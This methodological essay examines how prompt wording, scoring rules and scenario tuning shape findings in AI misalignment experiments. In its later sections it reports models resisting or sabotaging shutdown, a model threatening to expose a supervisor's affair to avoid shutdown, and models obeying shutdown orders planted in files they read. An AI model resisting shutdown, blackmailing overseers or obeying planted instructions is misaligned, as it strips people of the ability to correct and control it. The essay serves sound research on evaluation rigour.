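The way refusals are counted can be enough to change a conclusion. Suppose model A resists shutdown in 5 of 50 runs, declines to take part in 10 and complies in 35, while model B complies in all 50.

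| Treatment of A's 10 refusals | A's rate | p-value against B |
|---|---|---|
| Count as not resisting | 5 of 50 (10%) | 0.056 |
| Exclude | 5 of 40 (12.5%) | 0.015 |
| Count as resisting | 15 of 50 (30%) | 0.00002 |

A team could defend any of the three, though the last stretches the definition of resistance. The team could easily choose exclusion after seeing the ten refusals, and with good reason, because a model that refuses to take part has not shown how it would behave.

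Researchers have similar freedom in choosing the judge's instructions and the parsing rule, which a program uses to extract an answer from the text. The choice of metric can matter even more. If every cell has a true resistance rate of 2%, a team can accurately report either that models resisted in 2% of runs or that they resisted at least once in 64% of the cells.

Three wordings, two temperatures, three treatments of refusals, two judge prompts and three metrics combine into 108 specifications for comparing the same two models.

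### Cheap trials and invisible searches

Vaccaro argues that experiments on model behaviour are especially vulnerable because they are cheap to run and allow many defensible choices. Trying another configuration may take seconds and cost pennies. Experiments on people also allow many defensible choices, but recruiting and paying participants limits how many a researcher can try. Capability benchmarks are cheap to rerun, but their fixed questions and standard metrics leave fewer choices.

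Repeated attempts are also harder to detect in language-model experiments than in psychology. A researcher who tries twelve prompts in an afternoon may not remember doing so, whereas running a psychology experiment twelve times would probably leave traces in payments, ethics approvals and the memories of assistants. Vaccaro points out that the published paper will describe the final prompt in detail and omit the earlier versions. Publishing code doesn't help much, because it usually reproduces only the version that the researchers kept.

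The low cost of experiments also helps careful teams, who can check a surprising result on fresh transcripts the same day. The argument is therefore a better reason to doubt a single unreplicated result than to doubt the whole field.

Analysis is becoming as easy as data collection. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, gave AI agents three data sets, each with a hypothesis and a specified quantity to estimate. They made 4,946 runs with four language models and discarded a third of the runs after an automated audit. In the remaining runs, agents given the same data still often disagreed about whether it supported the hypothesis.

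The agents' instructions also affected the results. Bertran and colleagues told some agents that the hypothesis was implausible and encouraged others to search for an analysis that would support it. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher in the second group, depending on the data set. Describing the hypothesis as plausible, without encouraging a search, had a modest effect. This suggests that ordinary analysis choices make results vary, while a deliberate search shifts them towards a chosen answer. The audit reduced this shift but did not eliminate it.

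### 2,430 ways to test for anchoring

Vaccaro demonstrates the problem with anchoring, the tendency of people to give higher estimates after seeing a high number and lower ones after a low number. She tested it in language models with every combination of these choices:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Model (Gemini, OpenAI and Llama families) | 9 |
| System prompt (human-like persona, incentive, none) | 3 |
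| Distance of the anchor from a plausible answer | 3 |
| Way of presenting the anchor | 3 |
| Estimation question | 5 |
| Outliers included or excluded | 2 |

The product is 2,430 specifications. For each, she computed an anchoring index, which is zero if the anchor has no effect, positive if estimates move towards it and negative if they move away. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6, while the models' scores ranged from below zero to above 1. Depending on the specifications they chose, researchers could report human-like anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse.

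A team could even report that three models from different families all showed human-like anchoring. This is a demanding check if the team names the three models and one setting in advance. If each test has a 5% chance of a false positive in the predicted direction, all three will then agree by chance in one study in 8,000. If the team can instead pick the best of three models in each family, the chance that every family offers at least one false positive is (1 − 0.95³)³, or about 0.3%. The team may also be able to choose the setting after seeing the results. Vaccaro's design has 135 combinations of system prompt, distance, presentation and question. If these were independent, and the team could still pick the best model in each family, the chance that at least one combination would yield three agreeing models would be 32%.

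The width of Vaccaro's curve can reflect real differences between specifications as well as chance. A model may know the answer to one question and have to guess at another, so anchoring could differ between them. Distant anchors may also work differently from close ones. Vaccaro presents the exercise as an illustration and takes no position on whether models are subject to anchoring. The exercise does show that a result from a few of these specifications reveals very little about the rest.

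### Why a Bonferroni correction cannot repair this

Bonferroni's method divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Suppose a team publishes one comparison with a p-value of 0.004. At a threshold of 0.05, the result is significant in a family of 12 tests but not in a family of 13. The team ran one test, but the relevant number is how many others it might have run if the data had looked different, and nobody knows that number, including the team.

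A critic could count the 108 specifications in the earlier example, which gives a cut-off of 0.0005, or a set as large as Vaccaro's, which gives 0.00002. Such cut-offs would be far too strict because most of those specifications share transcripts. A critic who wanted to reject the result could also always think of a few more specifications. Simmons and colleagues considered correcting for researchers' choices but rejected the idea because it is unclear which choices contributed to a finding, and because without an exact rule for counting them the correction would become another flexible choice. They make a similar objection to Bayesian statistics, which require researchers to choose a prior and give them more analyses to try.

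Optional stopping is easier to handle if the team decides in advance when it will check the results. It can then adjust its significance cut-off for the number of checks, as researchers running medical trials have long done. The team can deal with other forks by listing the possible analyses and running them all.

### Reporting every path

Steegen and colleagues (2016) proposed multiverse analysis, in which researchers repeat an analysis on every data set that reasonable processing choices could produce. Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Making Uncertainty Visible*, use the name for a wider set of methods that also vary the statistical model. Their four steps are to list the decisions, find legitimate alternatives for each, discard combinations that make no sense, and run the rest.

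One reanalysis of a study that linked news coverage of China to a country's trade with China varied six analysis decisions, which gave 144 combinations. The estimated relationship was positive in all of them, and most of the 95% intervals excluded zero. A reader can therefore trust the direction of the result more than its exact size.

A specification curve plots the estimates from different reasonable analyses of the same data, from lowest to highest. Marks beneath each point show which options produced it, so a reader can see whether the low estimates all come from the same choice. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015) introduced the method in *Specification Curve*, using a disputed study which had found that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. They identified five decisions, such as which storms to exclude and how to measure the femininity of a name, and these produced 1,728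 reasonable specifications.

The estimated effect of a feminine name ranged from one fewer death to 12 more. Most estimates were in the direction the original study predicted, but only 37 specifications gave statistically significant support. Four published critiques had each proposed different analyses in which the effect disappeared. Simonsohn and colleagues note that nearly 1,700 such critiques were possible.

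The joint test checks whether the whole curve could have arisen by chance. Like Westfall and Young's procedure, it uses shuffled data. Simonsohn and colleagues repeatedly shuffle the names among the hurricanes and recompute all 1,728 estimates to see what curves look like when names have no effect. Researchers then summarise each curve by a single number, such as its median estimate or its number of significant results, and compare the real curve with the shuffled ones.

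Of the three published findings that Simonsohn and colleagues examined, one was robust, one weak and one not robust at all.

### A curve for models A and B

Suppose the team wants to claim that model A resists shutdown more than model B in one scenario. It regards its four system prompts as equally good settings for the comparison, and it has two scoring rules. That makes eight specifications, based on 400 transcripts. In order of the gap, the results are:

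| System prompt | Scoring rule | A, of 50 | B, of 50 | Gap in points | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Strict | 1 | 2 | −2 | 1.00 |
| 3 | Broad | 2 | 3 | −2 | 1.00 |
| 4 | Strict | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Strict | 2 | 1 | +2 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Broad | 3 | 2 | +2 | 1.00 |
| 4 | Broad | 4 | 2 | +4 | 0.68 |
| 1 | Strict | 5 | 0 | +10 | 0.056 |
| 1 | Broad | 6 | 0 | +12 | 0.027 |

A team that reported only the last row would say that one model resists in 12% of runs and the other never does. Across the full curve, the median gap is 2 points and the average is 3.25. The gap depends more on the prompt than on the scoring rule. Changing the prompt moves it by as much as 14 points, while changing the scoring rule moves it by at most 4.

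For the joint test, the team shuffles the labels A and B among the 100 transcripts under each prompt, with each transcript keeping both its scores, then recomputes and averages the eight gaps. About 13% of shuffles give an average gap at least as far from zero as 3.25 points, so the curve as a whole is weak evidence of a difference.

The same test can give strong evidence even when none of the eight comparisons is significant on its own. If A had resisted in five runs and B in one under every prompt, and the two scoring rules always agreed, each comparison would have a p-value of 0.20, but fewer than two shuffles in a thousand would give an average gap between A and B that wide.

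The team also chooses how to summarise the curve. If it counts significant specifications, it checks how often a shuffled curve contains at least one, which is 5.3% of the time. That is much closer to significance than the 13% it gets by averaging the gaps. The team should therefore decide how to summarise the curve before it sees the results.

### Objections to counting paths

Researchers also have to choose which paths go into the curve. If the team drops system prompt 3 because its wording now seems awkward, the average gap rises from 3.25 to 5 points and the joint p-value falls from 0.13 to 0.047. Doing this dishonestly takes no more skill than ordinary p-hacking. Linde and colleagues acknowledge that selecting the important combinations is a further degree of freedom, and recommend registering the selection in advance.

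Simonsohn and colleagues accept that competent researchers will draw up different sets of valid analyses. They claim only that a specification curve shows whether two teams disagree about which analyses are valid, or accept the same analyses but reported different ones. In the hurricane study, critics disputed which storms to include and how to treat damage. But even if a reader accepts the original study's decisions on both, changing almost any other arbitrary choice makes the result insignificant. An experimenter who reports a curve instead of a single result similarly makes it easier for a critic to identify a missing analysis and run it.

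Running every possible analysis doesn't solve the problem, because poor analyses can greatly outnumber good ones. In *A traveler's guide to the multiverse*, Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) show that five decisions with two options each produce 32 specifications. If one option is clearly better in every decision, only one of the 32, or 3%, makes the right choice throughout. With three options each, the share falls to 0.4%. They criticise a study of teenagers' well-being that included more than 15,000 measures built from parts of questionnaires. One of the full questionnaires had a reliability of about 0.80, but a single item from it would have had a reliability of only about 0.14.

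In the example of A and B, suppose the team adds a crude keyword search that finds no resistance in any transcript. This adds four specifications with a gap of zero, and the median gap falls from 2 points to 0. The joint test on the average gap stays at 13%, because the extra zeros shrink the real and shuffled averages by the same proportion. A keyword search that flagged transcripts at random would also weaken the joint test.

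A developer that wants a reassuring result could exploit this dilution by adding insensitive scoring rules until the typical effect vanishes. Researchers have the same freedom when they try to repeat someone else's experiment. In *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate*, Bryan et al. (2019) warn that this freedom can produce false failures as well as false successes.

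Del Giudice and Gangestad therefore divide decisions into three kinds. If the options are equivalent in principle, all of them belong in the curve. If one is better, researchers should use only that one. If nobody knows whether one is better, researchers can include them all but should treat the analysis as exploratory. For example, a judge that agrees well with human readers should replace a keyword search. Two paraphrases of a system prompt probably both belong in the curve.

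They also warn against mixing different questions in one curve. If the four system prompts differ in substance, for example because one tells the model to defer to staff and another tells it to finish every task, the gap between A and B may really vary from prompt to prompt. An average over the four would hide that variation, which is what the team most needs to know. The team should draw a separate curve for each prompt and use paraphrases, scoring rules and treatments of refusals as the forks. The same objection applies to averaging across the anchor distances and questions in Vaccaro's design.

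Finally, paths that share data are not independent evidence. The strict and broad rules score the same transcripts, so the two results at the top of A and B's curve come from the same six instances of resistance. If a team scored those transcripts in a hundred similar ways and found a gap every time, it would show that the gap doesn't depend on the scoring, but not that it would reappear in new transcripts. Counting the specifications that show a gap ignores this overlap. The joint test accounts for it because each shuffle affects all the specifications at once.

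A team can rescore its 6,000 transcripts under different rules without running the models again, but testing five wordings at three temperatures would require 15 grids, or 90,000 transcripts. The team will therefore be tempted to vary the scoring thoroughly and the prompts hardly at all, even though the prompts were what mattered in the curve for A and B.

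## Scenarios tuned until a behaviour appears or disappears

A specification curve covers only the prompts a team has listed when it starts collecting data. If the behaviour is rare, the team may have rewritten its scenario dozens of times by then. Järviniemi and colleagues had to revise their environments before any cases appeared, and they believe this is common in misalignment research. This search can lead to a false explanation of a model's behaviour, even if the final experiment is a single planned comparison of two cells.

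### Circular analysis and regression to the mean

Circular analysis, which neuroscientists also call double dipping, means selecting a scenario or a result because of its data and then using that selection to estimate or explain the effect. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives the example of researchers who record neurons' firing rates before and after a manipulation and find no overall change. They notice that some neurons sped up and others slowed down, so they group the neurons by their activity before the manipulation. They then find a significant difference between the groups, because the neurons that started low have increased their firing.

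The manipulation may have had no effect. Many neurons were in the low group only because they happened to be quiet during the first recording, and they returned to normal in the second. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of an extreme measurement to be followed by a more ordinary one. The highest cell in a grid drops for the same reason when a team reruns it.

Researchers can tune a scenario towards a result without noticing. According to *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings*, double dipping often stretches over months as researchers alternate between "preliminary" plots and "preliminary" tests until they forget which came first. A team that spends weeks rewriting a scenario and keeps only the latest draft can similarly forget whether it chose the wording before or after seeing the results.

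### Forty wordings and a threat that does nothing

Järviniemi and colleagues describe how tuning a scenario could mislead a study of self-preservation. A team writes a scenario in which the model faces discontinuation, and sees no misbehaviour. It keeps changing and rerunning the scenario until some misbehaviour appears. It then removes only the threat of discontinuation and finds that the model misbehaves less. The team concludes that the model was trying to preserve itself, but regression to the mean would have lowered the rate of misbehaviour anyway.

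Suppose that a model resists in 2% of runs whatever the wording, and that threats make no difference. The team tries 40 wordings, all containing the threat, with 50 runs each. A single wording has a 1.8% chance of showing four or more cases, so the chance that at least one of the 40 does is

1 − (1 − 0.0178)^40 ≈ 0.51

About half of such searches therefore find a wording with an apparent rate of 8% or more. If the team then deletes the threat and runs that wording another 50 times, it should expect one case of resistance. The rate would fall from 8% to 2%, and the threat would seem to account for three-quarters of the resistance.

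A significance test would at first prevent the mistake, since four cases against one gives a p-value of 0.36. But a careful team might then run the version without the threat 500 times. If the behaviour appears in 10 of those runs, comparing them with the original four cases in 50 gives a p-value of 0.03. The extra runs make the control more precise, but they don't correct for the luck that produced the original four cases.

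To solve this problem, the team should set aside the 50 runs that led it to choose the wording and run both versions again. With 500 new runs of each, it should see about ten cases with the threat and about ten without it.

### When the tuned wording really does have a high rate

Fresh runs are not enough if the wordings really differ. Suppose the average wording produces resistance in 5% of runs, but one of the 40 produces it in 20% because of an accident of phrasing. Repeated runs of that wording will keep giving about 20%. Removing the threat means deleting an email or rewriting a paragraph, which could easily disturb whatever made this wording unusual. If the edited scenario behaves like an average one, resistance will fall from 20% to 5% whether or not the threat mattered.

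With 500 runs of each version, that fall is far too large to be chance, and other teams could reproduce it. It would still be poor evidence about threats, because deleting an email about the office car park might have had the same effect. The team can check by making an edit of similar length that is unrelated to the model's survival. If resistance falls just as far, the threat doesn't explain it.

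It is better still to test the threat in many wordings, none of them chosen because it produced a high rate of misbehaviour with the threat present. Järviniemi and colleagues came close to this. They designed each environment so that they could vary the threat and the other features independently. They tested each revision of an environment on randomly drawn combinations of features and aimed to raise the average rate of misbehaviour across them, rather than tuning the one combination that seemed most likely to produce it.

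The example of 40 wordings shows why this helps. Suppose the team runs each wording 25 times with the threat and 25 times without, then picks the wording with the most cases overall. That wording still averages 3.6 cases, although its true rate would give one. But if the threat has no effect, each case is equally likely to come from either set of runs, so the chosen wording averages 1.8 cases with the threat and 1.8 without. The search therefore inflates the overall rate without biasing the comparison between runs with and without the threat.

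Järviniemi and colleagues also chose the models for these trials at random. If a team tunes its scenario on a single model, that model tends to look worse than the others, because the team kept only the changes that worked on it.

These precautions address construct validity, which is whether an experiment measures what it is meant to. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that the precautions do nothing for ecological validity, which is whether the results carry over to ordinary use. All their environments still came from a search for misbehaviour. They add that it is hard to judge how well the precautions worked.

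### What tuning is good for

Tuning a scenario is a sound way to show that a failure can occur, because one genuine case is enough, however many wordings the team tried. Järviniemi and colleagues accept tuning for this purpose as a form of red-teaming (attacking a system to find its faults). Tuning is a poorer basis for explaining the failure, because an explanation depends on a comparison, and tuning has raised the failure rate on one side of it.

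Research on scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues misaligned goals, often mixes these aims. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Researchers collected such anecdotes without working out how often they would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see.

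Summerfield and colleagues, who work at UK AISI, find similar faults in research on scheming. They argue that many of its claims rest on anecdotes, that studies often lack hypotheses and control conditions, that the theory is unclear, and that researchers describe models as having intentions that the experiments don't establish. They also object to overly broad scoring rules. One study of models playing chess counted unexpected moves as attempts to hack the game because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, although it might also have been playing badly.

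Summerfield and colleagues' complaint about elaborate scenarios bears most directly on tuning. In a 2025 experiment by Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic, Claude 4 read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues object that the scenario ruled out other ways for the model to reach its goal and put it under strong pressure, so the result is a poor guide to how often models would resort to blackmail in less contrived situations.

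Summerfield and colleagues also criticise experiments that tell a model both to answer as many questions as possible and to shut itself down. If the model wavers between the two instructions, researchers can report that it tried to avoid shutdown. They propose testing the same kind of conflict with a harmless subject. A model told to recommend one dessert, but also told that another is better, might waver just as much, and nobody would interpret that as a risk to humanity.

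Defenders of red-teaming can reply that controls matter much less when the aim is to refute a universal claim. If a developer wants its model never to blackmail anyone, a contrived counterexample is as good as a natural one. Lynch and colleagues also list the changes they made to bring out the behaviour. These points are a good defence of the blackmail result as a demonstration, but they don't extend to claims about how often or why models blackmail people, for which Summerfield and colleagues most want controls.

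One could also reply that the danger is great enough to justify acting on weak evidence. Summerfield and colleagues answer that researchers should not let the stakes affect how they assess the evidence. The two positions are compatible, because a developer can take precautions against a danger it considers unproven.

### The shutdown experiments

One team running shutdown experiments tuned the instructions until resistance disappeared. In the original study, Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would trigger a script that shut it down. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026), the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

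Schlatter and colleagues then told the models to comply with shutdown requests. Resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. When they made clear that the model should allow shutdown even if it interfered with the task, Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs. Its resistance fell to 2% only when the instructions gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

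Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a follow-up in a similar environment, mainly with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers read the model's reasoning after each version and revised the instructions. In the last version, the model received the shutdown instruction after it had submitted its answers, so the shutdown no longer interfered with its work.

| Version | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied (1,000 episodes each) | o3 and o4-mini complied (500 samples) |
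|---|---|---|
| No advance warning | 7% | |
| Advance warning, with an instruction to comply | 84% | |
| Shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% | 100% |
| The same, but the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% | 100% |
| Original instructions, shutdown after the task | 100% | 100% |

### What a correction would not change

These large differences are not due to chance, and no multiple-testing correction is needed to conclude that the instructions strongly affected what the models did. If the underlying compliance rate were the same for the second and third versions, the chance of a gap as wide as 84% against 100% would be less than one in 10^50. A Bonferroni correction for a million wordings would lower the significance threshold only to 0.00000005. The fall from about 90% to 2% in o3 would also pass that threshold.

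The cause is less certain, because the researchers changed several things and chose the scoring rule and the models. Google DeepMind counted an episode as compliant only if the model immediately made the request that would shut it down. A model therefore failed to comply if it first saved its work, submitted its answers early or looked around the file system. Palisade Research counted only successful sabotage, so the 93% of episodes in which Gemini failed to comply at first is not comparable with the 88% to 95% in the original study.

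A strict rule makes the final result of 100% more impressive, because it excludes even milder forms of resistance. But it also makes the starting point look worse, which exaggerates how much resistance the new instructions removed.

The third version also contained two changes. The researchers gave shutdown precedence, and they told Gemini to keep requesting tasks because they had noticed that it sometimes made no request, treating this as the way to accept the shutdown. The strict rule counted those episodes as non-compliance. Some of the rise from 84% to 100% may therefore come from telling a model that already accepted shutdown which action would count as compliance, and the published rates don't separate this from the effect of giving shutdown precedence.

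Different wordings of the same idea also gave different results. Palisade Research clarified its instructions in its own follow-up, but this did not eliminate resistance. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's clarified prompts in its own environment and found that they worked less well than DeepMind's prompts. A reader who knew only one of these follow-ups could reasonably conclude that clear instructions solve the problem or that they don't, depending on which one it was.

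### Tuning until resistance disappears

A team that tries many wordings can find one without resistance by luck, just as it can find one with resistance. Suppose a model resists in 5% of runs whatever the wording. If a team tries 40 wordings 50 times each, there is a 96% chance that at least one will show no resistance. Google DeepMind ran 1,000 episodes per wording, which makes such a chance result practically impossible. The version in which the model would be wiped and replaced also served as a rerun, because it kept the instruction about precedence and gave another 1,000 episodes without a failure.

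The objection about accidents of phrasing is harder to answer. The high rate of resistance occurred with one particular arrangement of maths problems, scripts and warnings, and many edits to that arrangement might have lowered the rate. Longer instructions might have lowered it merely by drawing more attention to the shutdown. A fair comparison would add a passage of the same length on an unrelated point, but Google DeepMind reports no such test.

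The researchers had a reason for their edit. In the reasoning they analysed from the second version, whenever Gemini failed to comply, it wrote that it needed to finish its task or avoid losing its progress. Summerfield and colleagues caution that such written reasoning may only partly reflect the process behind a model's output. Even so, this evidence makes the researchers' explanation more credible than if they had invented it after finding a wording that worked.

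The version in which the shutdown comes after the task is stronger evidence, because it didn't come from a search for better wording. The researchers restored the original instructions and removed the conflict they believed had caused the resistance. All three models then complied every time. If the models had valued survival for its own sake, some resistance should have remained.

Google DeepMind tested the final instructions on o3 and o4-mini, partly to check that it had not overfitted by finding a wording that worked only on Gemini. The instructions worked on both models, which makes this kind of overfitting unlikely. But 500 samples from each model give precise results for those two models and very little information about others. If the wording worked on only 22% of models, it would still work on both of two randomly chosen models about 5% of the time. The two tested models also came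 from the same developer, so their results may not be independent.

Neither of the two models tested was Grok 4, which had kept resisting in the original study. In that study, o3 already resisted in only 2% of runs once Schlatter and colleagues told it to comply, so testing the wording on Grok 4 would have been much more informative.

BlueDot, an organisation that runs short AI-safety projects, published a small replication. In December 2025, a participant ran o4-mini in Palisade Research's own environment, using the original scoring rule, which counts only interference with the shutdown. The model resisted in about 15 of 100 runs, but in none with instructions modelled on Google DeepMind's (p < 0.0001). So, at least for this model, resistance can disappear without Google DeepMind's environment or its stricter scoring rule. However, the replication used the same set of maths problems, and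 seeing no resistance in 100 runs is still consistent with a true rate of up to 3%.

### Does obedience to a patch refute the tendency?

Google DeepMind concluded that ambiguous instructions explain the resistance better than a survival drive does. It argued that wording affects behaviour so strongly in this environment that a mild preference for survival could not be measured. It did not claim to have ruled out a survival drive or to have found instructions that would work everywhere.

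Commenters on the post disputed what the result meant. One argued that a model may well realise that shutdown would stop it from finishing its task and still obey an explicit order to allow shutdown. Its obedience would then show only that the order currently outweighs that reasoning. Developers could patch each case they thought of, but the same reasoning would lead to other unwanted actions that no patch covered.

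One of the researchers replied that a model might avoid shutdown because it would interrupt the present task, or because the model had acquired a general inclination to preserve itself. The task-based explanation was enough to account for the experimental results, so he no longer counted them as evidence of a general inclination. The commenter answered that the task-based tendency is worrying enough, because being switched off would interfere with almost any task. A model could work this out anew in every conversation without any lasting wish to survive.

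Their underlying disagreement is about whether instructions can keep a model under control. The researcher thought that if a model's goals come from its instructions, developers can add an overriding instruction to permit shutdown. The commenter doubted that such instructions would keep working as training on long tasks makes models pursue their goals more persistently. Both would expect complete compliance after the task, so that result doesn't settle the disagreement. Another commenter suggested a more useful experiment, giving a model a goal through training and testing whether it resists shutdown when its instructions don't conflict.

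Another objection was that the advance warning had never been very ambiguous, because a student who has agreed to hand over their pen during a maths quiz if asked would not normally hide it. The researchers replied that an escape room is a better comparison, because a player there might think a sudden announcement was part of the puzzle. They had used a judge model to look for this idea in Gemini's reasoning, and had checked a sample of the judge's classifications by hand. The idea appeared in 33% of the non-compliant episodes without a warning and 89% of those with one.

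These percentages weaken the original result as evidence about real shutdowns. They also weaken the reassuring result, since a model might comply because it treats the situation as a test.

Thorstad accepts that some current models resist shutdown in some situations, but gives four reasons not to conclude that future systems would do so when their actions threatened a catastrophe. The task involved no serious harm, the evidence came from a single study of a single task, most of the resistance came from one of the thirteen models, and Google DeepMind's clearer instructions eliminated the resistance. The first two reasons are sound. The third is true only when the instructions tell the models to comply, since three models resisted in about 90% of runs without that instruction. The fourth does not cover Grok 4, the model referred to in the third.

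### Results on models from 2026

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of this tuning by sampling its situations at random from existing data. The team drew 50 tasks or recorded sessions from each of three software-engineering data sets and inserted a shutdown request at randomly chosen points, so neither the tasks nor the points were chosen because they produced resistance. They used six fixed requests, such as a plain order to stop and a notice that the model had almost used up its text budget. In total, they ran 63,000 tests on seven recent models.

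Each model could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from its authorised operator. Under these conditions, the models failed to comply in 3.6% of tests on Terminal-Bench 2, 1.4% on SWE-chat (real developers' sessions) and 0.8% on SWE-bench Verified. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7% on Terminal-Bench, but only 0.9% on SWE-bench. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% on all three.

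The highest rate was picked from 21 combinations of model and data set, but each combination has 3,000 tests, so luck in individual runs can't explain much of it. The choice of situation matters far more. Qwen failed to comply 21.6% of the time when the request came in the first tenth of a Terminal-Bench recording, compared with 2.9% in the last tenth. A team that always interrupted the model at the same point could have reported either figure, depending on the point it chose.

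Models failed to comply much more often in earlier runs without the signature check. On Terminal-Bench, the rate fell from 23.0% without the check to zero with it for Fable 5, and from 47.5% to 11.7% for Qwen. As in Google DeepMind's experiment, making the situation clearer removed most of the resistance, although here the doubt was about who had sent the request. Some of that resistance may have been sensible. When Biyani and colleagues hid unauthorised shutdown requests in files the models read while working, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32 and Fable 5 obeyed one.

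The reason given for a shutdown also seems to have mattered, even when the order was clear. Without the signature check, the models ignored the budget warning in 31.1% of Terminal-Bench runs but ignored a request from a human overseer in only 3.1%, although both requests ended by telling the model to terminate immediately. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 took one budget warning as a reason to hurry up and apply its fix. A study that used only the budget warning would have found a rate ten times as high as one that used only the overseer's request.

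Doubt about the sender can't explain every failure either. On SWE-chat, 60.8% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had checked the signature and found it genuine. The stated reason was often to finish the work first, as the commenters on Google DeepMind's post would expect, but a stated reason doesn't establish the cause.

The scoring rule again counted some responses as non-compliant in which the model agreed to stop and did not ask for a delay, but chose the action for postponing the shutdown. These made up 18.5% of the non-compliant SWE-chat responses for which the researchers had a stated reason. Counting them as compliant would lower the SWE-chat non-compliance rate from 1.4% to about 1.1%.

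These tests also measure milder behaviour than the original experiment did. The models had no shutdown script to disable, and they counted as non-compliant if they postponed the shutdown, refused it or carried on working. Biyani and colleagues note that a model would score as fully compliant if it manipulated its operator into never asking for a shutdown. Their confidence intervals account for variation between tasks but treat the six requests as fixed, so they don't show how much the rates would change with six different requests.

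## Pre-registration and the objections to it

Readers of a paper on shutdown resistance can seldom tell how many prompts, models and scoring rules the team tried before choosing the ones it reports. With pre-registration, researchers file a dated record of their hypotheses, design and analysis in a public archive before collecting data, so anyone can later compare the paper with the record and see which choices the team made in advance. Medical researchers adopted the practice well before psychologists did. According to Vaccaro, the American trial registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000 and now has over half a million entries, while the Open Science Framework, an archive many psychologists use, has more than 100,000 registrations.

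### What registration fixes and what it leaves alone

The blog post *Why we need pre-registration* (2013) uses random numbers to demonstrate the problem. In most runs, a four-factor analysis of variance found at least one significant effect, although the data contained no real effects. A researcher who had predicted a particular interaction would find it in only one run in 20. The paper could read the same whether the researcher predicted the interaction or stumbled on it, but only a researcher who predicted it could have registered the prediction.

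Pre-registration prevents the data from influencing the choice of analysis. The p-value then has its usual meaning, because the team would have run the same test on any other data set. Readers can also count the comparisons in the registered plan, so they can apply a Bonferroni correction even if the paper reports only one.

The record also separates confirmatory analysis, which the team fixed before seeing the data, from exploratory analysis, which it thought of after looking at the data. Researchers can still explore as much as they like, provided they don't present the results as tests of a prediction.

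Registering tests doesn't correct for their number, so a team that registers all 300 comparisons between models still has to choose a correction.

Pre-registration doesn't improve a poor experiment. If models treat a scenario as a puzzle, they will do so whether or not the team registered the study. A judge model that misclassifies polite objections as resistance will make the same error in a registered study, and a study of three models from one developer will still provide little evidence about other developers' models.

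### Registered reports and the record in psychology

An ordinary registration doesn't oblige anyone to publish the result, but a registered report does. As *Practical routes to preregistration* explains, a journal reviews the plan before the researchers collect any data. If the editor and reviewers approve it, the journal promises to publish the finished paper whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow the plan. They can make only minor changes to it, with the editor's permission, but they may add exploratory analyses. The journal *Cortex* launched the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals now offer it. Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot (2019), in *Registered reports*, trace the idea back to a parapsychology journal that tried a version of it in the mid-1970s.

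Four comparisons of registered and unregistered studies in psychology give quite different results. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) reports the most recent and summarises the other three, by Schäfer and Schwarz, Scheel and colleagues, and Toth and colleagues. A positive result here means one that supports the hypothesis.

| Comparison | Kind of registration | Positive results, registered | Positive results, unregistered |
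|---|---|---|---|
| Schäfer and Schwarz | Both kinds | 64% | 79% |
| Scheel and colleagues | Registered reports only | 44% | 96% |
| Toth and colleagues | Both kinds | 48% | 66% |
| Van den Akker and colleagues | Ordinary registration only | 69% | 68% |

Effect sizes follow a similar pattern. Schäfer and Schwarz found a median correlation of 0.16 in registered studies and 0.36 in the others. Van den Akker and colleagues found an average of 0.29 in registered studies and 0.36 in the others, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.175) and the medians were almost equal. Vaccaro cites all of these studies except Toth's as evidence that registered studies report smaller effects and more null results, but van den Akker's study doesn't support that claim.

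Part of the disagreement comes from how the studies counted results. Scheel and colleagues counted only the first hypothesis in each paper, which is usually the one the researchers most hoped to support, whereas van den Akker and colleagues counted them all. They also matched each of their 193 registered studies with an unregistered one on a similar topic from the same year, and left out registered reports. Their null result is not very precise, since the 99% interval for the share of positive results runs from about 13 percentage points lower in registered studies than in unregistered ones to 11 points higher.

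Publication bias probably explains much of the rest. A journal that has accepted a registered report can't reject it for a null result. Journals can still reject ordinary registered studies for null results, and researchers may never submit them. The published studies that van den Akker and colleagues sampled may therefore have been selected for positive results even if registration prevented p-hacking. The low share of positive results in registered reports is better evidence for the effect of guaranteed publication than for the effect of registration.

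None of the four comparisons randomly assigned researchers to register. Van den Akker and colleagues point out that those who choose to register may be more conscientious, or more junior. Researchers may also save registered reports for hypotheses they doubt, which would produce more null results even if registration didn't change how they work. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study that partly addresses these concerns. In it, 353 researchers rated 29 registered reports against 57 ordinary papers on similar topics, and half of the pairs shared a lead author or a journal. The registered reports scored much higher for rigour and no lower for novelty.

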